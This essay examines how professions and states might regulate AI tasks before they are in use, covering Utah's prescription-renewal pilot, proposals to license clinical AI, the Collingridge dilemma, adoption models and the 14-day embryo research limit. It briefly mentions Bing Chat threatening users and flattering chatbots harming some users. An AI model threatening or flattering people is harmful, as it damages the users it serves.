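# How professions should regulate AI capabilities that are not yet in use

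## What professions control, and what "not yet in use" means

Professional regulation is how an occupation and the state decide who may do certain work and how they must do it. Medicine and law are the standard examples, and much of finance is regulated similarly. Members get an exclusive right to do the work, and in exchange they sit exams, follow written standards and accept that they can lose the right to practise. These arrangements were developed for human practitioners. AI systems now do some of the same work in tests, or seem likely to soon, often before any practitioner may lawfully delegate it to them.

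Regulators can write rules before such a tool arrives or wait for evidence from its use. Waiting lets them learn more but makes the tool harder to control, a trade-off known as the Collingridge dilemma. The choice depends partly on the profession's powers and partly on how soon the tool is likely to be used.

### Who holds which power

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma, who wants AI engineers to become a licensed profession, describes how professions usually work. Members need a licence, and must complete standardised training and prove their competence before admission. They follow binding technical and ethical guidelines, and a tribunal of their peers can take away their livelihood if they fall below a minimum standard of care. So a profession controls admission, practice standards and discipline. It has less power over statutes, because its associations can draft bills and lobby for them,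 but legislators vote.

No single body holds all of this, and the split varies by country and field.

| | Admission and discipline | Practice standards | State regulator of products, firms or markets | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, US | State medical boards or licensing agencies | State boards, specialty societies | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | American Medical Association (AMA) |
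| Medicine, UK | General Medical Council, with a separate tribunal | General Medical Council, royal colleges | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | British Medical Association |
| Finance, US | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for brokers; federal or state regulators for investment advisers | FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | SEC | Trade associations |
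| Finance, UK | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly with employers | FCA | FCA | Trade associations |
| Law, US | State supreme courts, often through a state bar | State courts, mostly on an American Bar Association model | None for legal software as such | American Bar Association, state bars |
| Law, England and Wales | Solicitors Regulation Authority and Bar Standards Board, with separate tribunals | The same two bodies | Legal Services Board, which oversees them | Law Society, Bar Council |

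In medicine, the division between professional body and state regulator is fairly clear, with medical boards overseeing doctors and the FDA overseeing products. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which supports the US boards but does not itself license or discipline anyone, endorsed this division in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It wrote that boards regulate licensed physicians, not their tools, and should avoid regulating matters outside their authority.

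A licensing board may have only advisory power. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. State officials refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the board only advises the department and its licensing division.

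Control is less clear-cut in finance, where the FCA, a public regulator, does much of what a professional body does elsewhere. It authorises firms, approves their senior managers and can ban people from the industry. FINRA is a private body, but it examines and expels brokers under the SEC's supervision. Voluntary credentials such as the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification carry prestige, but the law seldom requires them. In the legal profession, the American Bar Association's model rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and no agency on either side of the Atlantic clears legal software before sale the way the FDA clears medical devices.

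In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to press for laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to the text in the Awesome Capital blog post *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). The same month the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged Utah's medical board to advocate for physician oversight in the renewal pilot. The health policy director of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license medical AI, told the Associated Press that resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have a financial interest in physician oversight, but that doesn't show whether their safety warnings are right.

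### Four stages before and during use

"Not yet in use" covers several situations. A capability is *predicted* when someone expects a system to do a task but nobody has shown it doing so. It is *demonstrated* when a system has done the task in a test, *permitted* when the law or a regulator allows its use on real clients, and *adopted* when practitioners use it routinely. These stages apply to tasks rather than products, so one product can be at several stages at once.

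Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal pilot, predicts that AI will take over many routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results, so that doctors can manage thousands more patients (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Some of this work is closer to use. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an agent from a company called UpDoc that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests within limits that a clinician sets, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a slide deck in which an FSMB lawyer gave personal views to athletic-training regulators. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, so presumably it does not count this agent as one. Nobody has yet shown AI handling the whole workload while one doctor manages thousands of extra patients.

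Complex diagnosis has reached the demonstrated stage. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. In simulation, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*) and diagnosed 83% of them (Fox News, 2026, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*). It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, and the study passed peer review (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). In practice, specialists would often see such cases, so the margin over ordinary care is probably smaller than the comparison with generalists suggests.

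The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) permits Doctronic's system to authorise renewals of existing prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The narrow permission lasts twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more, and as of July 2026 human doctors still reviewed every order.

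In a national survey in June 2026, 81% of US physicians reported using AI, more than double the 2023 rate. The FSMB lawyer's slides, which cite the survey, also list an average of only 2.3 uses per physician and rank scheduling, transcription and documentation first by volume among the AI that practitioners encounter. Medicine has therefore adopted clerical AI, but the survey is poor evidence that AI has taken over diagnosis or treatment.

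AI has now been shown to be capable of many of the tasks that matter most to professions, but it is not permitted to do them. In 2023, for example, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as a task that a language model could make at least twice as fast. Anthropic's researchers accepted that rating in *Labor market impacts* but had never observed their model, Claude, doing the task. They listed legal constraints among the reasons why use lags behind capability, along with model limitations, software requirements and human checking. Refills face a legal constraint because state and federal law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals.

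Rules don't explain the whole lag. The same researchers estimated that language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude use covered 33%. Programmers need no licence, so something other than professional regulation is limiting use there. The 33% also counts only one company's model, and the 94% includes tasks AI can speed up, which is a lower bar than doing them alone.

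The stages also do not always come in order. Utah allowed Doctronic to handle refills before anyone had published a demonstration that it could. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's only publication at that point, a paper by its own scientists, compared its diagnoses with those of doctors and did not test refills.

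### The missing licensee

Professional duties apply to people because people can be held accountable for them. When a patient complains about a harmful prescription, for example, every step of the board's response requires a licence holder. The board identifies the prescriber, asks for their reasoning, compares it with what a reasonable colleague would have done, and can then order retraining or suspend the licence.

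The FSMB's 2024 policy fits AI into this scheme by keeping the doctor responsible. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even when the algorithm is too complex to explain, the physician must offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and say why acting on it was sound. The federation also wants scrutiny to increase as a tool's function comes closer to the practice of medicine. But that scrutiny applies to "the licensee using the tool", and the scheme does not cover a system that acts without one.

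When a system acts alone, a board loses the person it would question and punish. It also loses the professional's ability to refuse, which works before any harm occurs. Sharma emphasizes this ability in engineers, since a licensed engineer could turn down a company's order to build something faster if obeying risked malpractice. A doctor can likewise decline to sign a refill they think is unsafe, whatever the employer prefers, whereas software runs as its owner configured it.

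Utah's agreement with Doctronic is an example of this loss, because it moved control from a profession disciplining its member to an office managing a contract. The state's licensing division agreed not to take enforcement action over the system's renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also agreed not to discipline any provider whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry a person's name without exposing that person to the usual penalties. A patient who is harmed can still sue the company, and the state can end the agreement at any time, which would make ordinary enforcement available again.

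The difficulty is smaller where firms as well as people hold licences. A company that offers automated investment advice in the US generally has to register as an adviser itself, and in the UK it needs FCA authorisation, so the regulator can fine or close the firm. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorises law firms too. US medicine and US law rely much more on licensing individuals, and many states bar companies from practising medicine. In the FSMB lawyer's view, a board has authority over the licensee, but its authority over the tool depends on the statute.

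Some proposals would close the gap by licensing the AI system itself. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a network of conservative state legislators, would set up an advisory board for autonomous clinical practice inside the state's licensing division. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* argues for licensing over prohibition. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more demanding version in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on the national medical licensing exams. It would then work under supervision, as a resident does, and receive a licence for a defined scope. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two.

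The exam is the easiest requirement to meet, since one medical AI company, OpenEvidence, already reports a perfect score on questions in that style. Supervision and renewal matter more, because an exam result for one version of a system is weak evidence about the next. Revocation would not deter a system as it does a doctor, because the system has no livelihood to lose. The deterrent has to reach the company or clinic that runs it, and Bergman wants the deploying institution to carry real responsibility. Washington State's medical commission has instead drafted a policy that only human beings can hold a licence.

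### The kinds of rule available

In 2025 US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, by the count in Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*. They treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic question of design. A rule of the preventive sort, a pre-deployment rule, binds before a tool is in ordinary use. An after-the-fact rule or penalty follows evidence of harm or benefit. Professions and the states that charter them can choose among eight responses, and can combine them:

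- A ban forbids a use outright, as California's AB 489 forbids AI systems to pass themselves off as licensed medical professionals.
- Prior approval keeps a tool off the market until a regulator has examined it, which is how the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, as Bressman, Shachar and Stern noted in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025).
- A general duty, such as competence or confidentiality, binds the licensed person and names no technology.
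- A regulatory sandbox waives named rules for a named firm for a limited time, in exchange for monitoring and data; Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted them for healthcare AI by June 2026.
- An expiry date ends a rule or a waiver on a set day unless someone renews it.
- A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule into force or loosens it.
- A standby rule is fully drafted but not adopted, and its drafters keep it ready until evidence shows a need.
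- No action leaves existing law as it stands.

Doing nothing permits autonomous AI to perform a task unless a statute already reserves that task for licensed people, as with prescribing. In that case, a legislature that does nothing keeps a ban on autonomous AI that it never debated.

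## The Collingridge dilemma and the arguments for acting early or waiting

### The dilemma and Collingridge's answer

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this is seldom the case. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

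Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy explained in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things as well. Collingridge called such a technology entrenched; economists usually speak of lock-in. The same could happen in a clinic. Once software handles prescription refills, the clinic may let go the staff who handled them, and it would then have to hire and train new staff before it could switch the software off.

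Most attempts to solve the dilemma try to improve the predictions. Collingridge expected that to fail with anything really new. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, so people should look for mistakes and correct them. He therefore advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to undo. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the damage in the meantime is small, and they can correct it quickly.

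*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) revisits Collingridge's books because later writers often cited the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument. It lists the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power and the US space shuttle had all of these. Most professional AI has few of them, since a firm can cancel a software subscription much faster than it can close a reactor. Such software is more likely to be hard to remove because of the staffing, training and habits that people build around it.

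Collingridge also warned that forecasts can bring about what they predict. Electricity planners assumed high growth in demand to be safe, and built power stations to match. Consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and demand grew as forecast. He called this the hedging circle, and professions could fall into a similar one. If hospitals expect AI to read most scans and so train fewer radiologists, the resulting shortage will make the AI necessary and appear to confirm the forecast.

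Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money. A regulator can't tell how much to spend on monitoring and fast repairs without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, and that requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had given up on. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out what it would cost to monitor exhaust fumes. In Croy's view, most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and full knowledge. People could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than earlier generations could predict those of the petrol car.

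I think this is right about professional AI, or at least the simpler kinds, because these tools take over tasks whose usual failures are known.

A system that renews prescriptions will probably make some of the errors that doctors and pharmacists already make, such as missing a drug interaction, so a medical board can plan much of the monitoring and estimate its cost. The board will find it harder to predict what happens to patients who stop seeing a doctor.

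Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which need large, quick action. He distrusted experts, whom he thought too optimistic and too close to the organisations that commission them. This distrust poses a problem for professions, where experts write the rules and may have incomes to protect.

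### Reasons to act early, and the replies

The argument from precaution starts with irreversible harm. If regulators expect to learn more, it can be better to delay a step they can't reverse, even when it looks worthwhile on present evidence. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value."

Permanent harm is different from permanent adoption. A death from a wrong prescription is permanent, but the state can still switch the system off to protect other patients. Adoption is permanent when the state can no longer do that, and option value mostly concerns this kind of permanence. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who run out of medicine while a board waits for a study. So whether precaution favours a ban depends on how the harms of allowing the system compare with the harms of delaying it.

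Lock-in is a stronger argument where adoption is quick. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, and that habits, organisations and laws change slowly even if the technology improves fast.

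The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, found that only 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer. Among very large firms in finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%. Large banks and law firms may therefore have less time to prepare than the average firm.

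Professional rules slow adoption, so a state that reserves prescribing for licensed people can't cite the slow spread of AI prescribing as a reason to drop the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suits professional regulation fairly well, because a rule on who may let software renew a prescription applies at deployment, which is where they want policymakers to focus.

Rulemaking is slow, which is another reason to start early. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes the gap between technology and law partly to people, who quickly build new tools into their daily lives, and partly to governments, which have become worse at adapting. If a rule takes three years to write, a board that waits for clear evidence of harm will act three years after it gets that evidence. But a slow process also delays repeal,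 so an early mistake lasts longer. Slow rulemaking is therefore a better reason to draft rules early than to make them binding early.

### Reasons to wait, and the replies

Early rules can aim at the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, tell this story as a warning, but they don't conclude that governments should wait, because they think waiting is also a decision that shapes what society builds in the meantime. They also reject the idea that legislators get only one chance, since people can change a rule once they understand the problem better.

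Narayanan and Kapoor give more recent examples of people anticipating the wrong harms. Many expected AI to manipulate elections, which has largely not happened, while most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users. They conclude that institutions should build resilience, the ability to react quickly to unexpected harms. But this takes preparation, because a board can't react quickly to bad AI advice if nobody has to report it and the board has no power to suspend the tool.

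Early rules can also prevent benefits that no one then sees. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo that found a 35% fall in patenting on medical implants after courts looked likely to extend product liability. The finding shows that legal uncertainty can discourage invention, but it's an odd argument for waiting, because the companies cut back for fear of a penalty imposed after the fact. A clear early rule might have deterred them less. Patents are also only a rough measure of what patients lost.

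The objection that rules harden seems to me the most serious one.

 

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to revise rules as they learn, but they concede that agreement is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change. Officials may also revise rules for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and rules that are easy to revise are easier for lobbies to change. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act before the Act was fully in force, and commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move.

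Rules that have become hard to change tend to protect the people and firms already doing the work. They know the requirements and have already paid to meet them, while a newcomer has to pay before it earns anything. Waiting to regulate doesn't necessarily help newcomers either, because it leaves any existing ban on autonomous AI in place. Where there is no ban, the first AI companies to arrive can become established and resist later rules.

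### How much evidence a rule needs

Much of this dispute is now about "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

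Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence underrepresents some harms. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. Subtle effects on society are harder to measure than test scores, and technology companies fund or employ many AI researchers. A record without accidents can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount safety warnings.

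Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used doubt to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar demands. Five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it, and Casper and colleagues accept part of it.

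They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They write that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of advanced models, incident reporting, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

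A medical board could apply the same distinction. It might put off deciding whether to ban AI refills while requiring every clinic that uses them to log each renewal and report errors. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that the largest AI developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on the list. This reply is weaker for a two-lawyer firm or a rural clinic, which has made no such promise and has no compliance department. Boards would have to keep the paperwork short, or the process rules would favour large incumbents.

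### What economic models add

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, ask how fast a society should adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that a disaster lies ahead, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If it strikes, some sectors can't go back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when:

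extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back

μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it does, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half. After twenty years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%.

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the least dangerous sectors and speeding up later. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the possible damage is also larger, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. This holds only when the damage would exceed the technology's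 benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes set sector by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They call the ban a regulatory sandbox, although it differs from the sandboxes in Utah and Texas, which waive rules for named firms. They urge caution about their conclusions. The 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about disaster risk and damage, so a profession shouldn't treat them as a timetable.

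The assumption that matters most for professions is that regulators learn about a technology over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans calls this lab learning and finds that it never gives a reason to speed up adoption. The alternative is learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only through use. If regulators learn by doing and can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn favours faster adoption, even for some regulators who expect the technology to do more harm than good. If they can't withdraw it, an optimistic regulator should adopt more slowly, while a pessimistic one may still want a little early use.

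Professional AI involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can test a prescription refill system on old records and count the wrong doses without putting patients at risk, but they can't learn from those records whether doctors will stop checking the system's work. Medical boards in other states can learn from Utah's pilot without running their own, but if every state waits for another to go first, there will be no pilot to learn from.

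### A two-period example

For example, suppose a tool has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. In each of two periods, using it yields a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 40 if it is harmful. The expected value of using it for one period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5. Using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful.

If the regulator allows the tool and can withdraw it later, the first period is worth 5. In the second period it keeps the tool only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, for a total of 14. If withdrawal is impossible, both periods are worth 5 and the total is 10. If the regulator bans the tool while a study shows whether it is harmful, the first period is worth nothing and the second 9, for a total of 9. If it bans the tool and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later, worth 5. A pilot at one-tenth scale that shows whether the tool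 is harmful is worth 0.5 in the first period and 9 in the second, for a total of 9.5.

The last column repeats the sums with a harm of 100, which makes one period's use worth −1.

| First-period choice | Total value, harm of 40 | Total value, harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, with withdrawal possible | 14 | 8 |
| Allow, with withdrawal impossible | 10 | −2 |
| Ban while a study settles the question | 9 | 9 |
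| Ban and learn nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Pilot at one-tenth scale that settles the question | 9.5 | 8.9 |

With the larger harm, reversibility and learning matter much more than the date. Allowing the tool now and banning it until the study's results are in differ by only 1, whereas losing the power to withdraw it makes the outcome worse by 10, and banning it without a study makes the outcome worse by 9. With the smaller harm, all three matter about equally. Waiting for the study makes the outcome worse by 5, and losing either reversibility or the study makes it worse by 4.

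A regulator should also tolerate more harm if it can withdraw the tool. In that case, allowing the tool at once is better than waiting for the study as long as the harm is below 90, compared with 45 if the tool can't be withdrawn.

The pilot is never the best choice in the table, because the study is free and always gives the right answer. If only real use can reveal the harm, the study is no longer an option, and with a harm of 100 the pilot, at 8.9, beats both full permission and a ban. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments of this kind over a pause.

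The example makes three simplifications that could change the answer. It assumes the regulator knows the exact probability of harm, which Collingridge thought nobody knows for a new technology. It assumes that harm shows up within one period, although poor checking habits or the loss of a skill might take many years to notice. It adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a small convenience for many patients can outweigh a serious injury to a few who never agreed to the risk.

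It also assumes that regulators act on what they learn. If they have only an even chance of lifting the ban after a favourable study, the ban is worth 4.5 instead of 9. Similarly, a permission that is reversible in law may be irreversible in practice once clinics depend on the tool. With a harm of 100, that reduces the permission's value from 8 to −2.

Finally, the tool stays the same in both periods, but AI companies often update their systems. A pilot's result, like an exam result, may not apply to the next version.

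## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

In many countries, scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. When a US government board proposed this limit in 1979, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week, and nobody came close to day 14 until 2016. The limit's history therefore gives some idea of the drawbacks of making a rule decades before the capability exists.

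### Where the limit came from

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory, was born in 1978. IVF also gave researchers access to human embryos, and the US health department had to decide whether to fund research on them. Its Ethics Advisory Board concluded in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) that an embryo deserves profound respect, but not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person. The board found research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation, by which time an embryo in the body has normally finished implanting in the uterus.

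In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock chose almost the same point for a different reason. It emphasised the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on the 14th or 15th day and is a precursor of the brain and spinal cord, according to the Royal Society of Canada. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, the first national law of its kind. Research on an embryo must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research.

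Other countries passed similar laws. The US did not, and scientists there followed the limit as a guideline.

### Why day 14, and why a number

Until about day 14 an embryo can still split into twins, and its body axis and nervous system have not begun to form. The loss of the ability to twin matters to people who think moral status depends on being a distinct individual. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) calls the date "somewhat arbitrary" but accepts that it marks a clear stage of development. It describes the limit as a compromise between people with strong and conflicting beliefs about embryos. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person from fertilisation would allow no research, and someone who thinks it is only tissue would see no reason to stop at two weeks.

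A number is also much easier to enforce than a principle. An inspector can compare the date on which a laboratory fertilised an egg with the date on which it destroyed the embryo. An inspector cannot check for "profound respect" in this way, and people who accept that principle disagree about what it requires. The US board combined it with permission for two weeks of research. The Church of England's General Synod used the same words in 2003, and the Bishop of Chelmsford quoted them in June 2026 when she told the House of Lords that nobody should go past day 14 (Hansard, 2026). The HFEA has recommended a longer limit while promising that the embryo's "special status" will remain its guiding principle. If the Act had contained only the principle, the regulator would have had to settle this disagreement again for every application.

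A limit set in days still needs some care in drafting. Canada's 2004 law excludes any time when an embryo's development is suspended, so an embryo doesn't use up its 14 days while frozen. British law's reference to the primitive streak covers an embryo that develops faster than usual, but someone has to check for the streak.

### What happened when scientists reached the limit

According to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*, two research groups, one in the UK and one in the US, reported in 2016 that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days, up from a previous maximum of seven. Both groups stopped at the limit, although only the British one was bound by a national law.

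It is less clear how much longer the embryos would have survived. By 2019 scientists had grown monkey embryos to day 21, which suggests that human embryos could also pass day 14, but Clark and colleagues warn against assuming that the two species develop alike. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, said in December 2026 that research past day 14 "looks increasingly feasible". British law prevents scientists from testing whether it is.

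Calls to move the limit came almost immediately. BioEdge reported a suggestion to extend it to 21 days, and a group of US ethicists asked in *Nature* for a re-evaluation. The Nuffield Council held a workshop, whose participants saw large potential benefits but no particular reason to expect rapid progress. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* reports that Jonathan Montgomery, the Council's former chair, thought Parliament unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case. The Council had no plans for further work.

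The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) acted first. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but funders, regulators and journal editors consult them. The 2016 edition listed growing embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity, and in May 2021 the society removed it from the list. Clark and colleagues, who sat on the working group, report that most members wanted to extend the limit, some disagreed, and all eventually accepted the removal.

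The members who wanted to keep the limit for now argued that scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development and still had much to learn from it. They also thought researchers should first show the public what the original compromise had achieved. Those who wanted to extend the limit pointed to the weeks that follow, when many pregnancies fail and the heart and nervous system begin to form. Studying this stage would mean growing embryos until about day 26 to 30. They added that donors usually give embryos left over from IVF, which clinics would otherwise destroy.

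The society did not replace the old limit with a new one. Research past day 14 now appears in none of its categories, as the Hastings Center pointed out. The ISSCR asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead a public discussion. Where the public broadly supports such research and the law allows it, a specialist committee could consider individual projects. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the guidelines group, told The Independent that the society was "definitely not giving the green light yet".

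Critics doubted that any such restraint would last. The society had also created a category for research that it does not "currently" permit, which the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* compared to a parking lot on the way to approval. The society dropped its ban five years after scientists first came close to the limit, which supports the critics' suspicion. But the old ban had never faced a serious request for an exception, so one would expect the same timing from a reasonable review.

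In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that researchers be allowed to apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands had already proposed the same limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would also have to change or remove the law's reference to the primitive streak, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reported. Otherwise experiments would still have to end when the streak appears, at about day 14.

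Parliament has changed neither. In the June 2026 Lords debate, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, an order that needs no new Act. The government's spokesperson replied that reform of the Act would have to wait because the current session's programme was full.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended an upper limit of 30 days, two more than the HFEA had proposed. The extra days would give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Anyone who wanted to study embryos past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Inspectors could still check compliance by counting the days.

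The Council relied partly on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the participants knew about the benefits only because scientists had told them. She argued that scientists also stand to gain most directly, and that their similar promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. So the dialogue is decent evidence of what people would accept if the promised treatments were likely, but it can't show that the treatments are likely.

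### Embryo models and the missing fertilisation

Scientists can now grow human stem cells into structures that resemble all or part of an early embryo. In 2021 several groups reported embryo models that mimic the embryo at about the stage when it implants. These models could help explain miscarriage without using up donated embryos. They fall outside the 14-day limit because the count starts at fertilisation, and making a model involves no fertilisation.

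Counting from when the cells go into the dish would not help much, because a model's age in the dish is a poor guide to how developed it is. A model may imitate only a few days of development, and some imitate later stages without passing through the earlier ones. The primitive streak is a better marker for models that imitate a whole embryo. But a strict streak rule might also stop research on models that reproduce only the tissues that form around the same time as the streak and could never develop further.

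The ISSCR has taken three approaches to embryo models in nine years. In 2016 its 14-day limit also covered "organized embryo-like structures", and reviewers had to judge whether a structure had the potential to become an organism, a criterion they found hard to define. In 2021 the society asked whether a model was "integrated", meaning that it represented the whole embryo with its supporting tissues. Integrated models needed full review but were exempt from the 14-day limit. The ISSCR (2025) dropped this distinction. All three-dimensional models now need a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. Nobody may transfer one to a uterus or grow it to the point where it might survive on its own.

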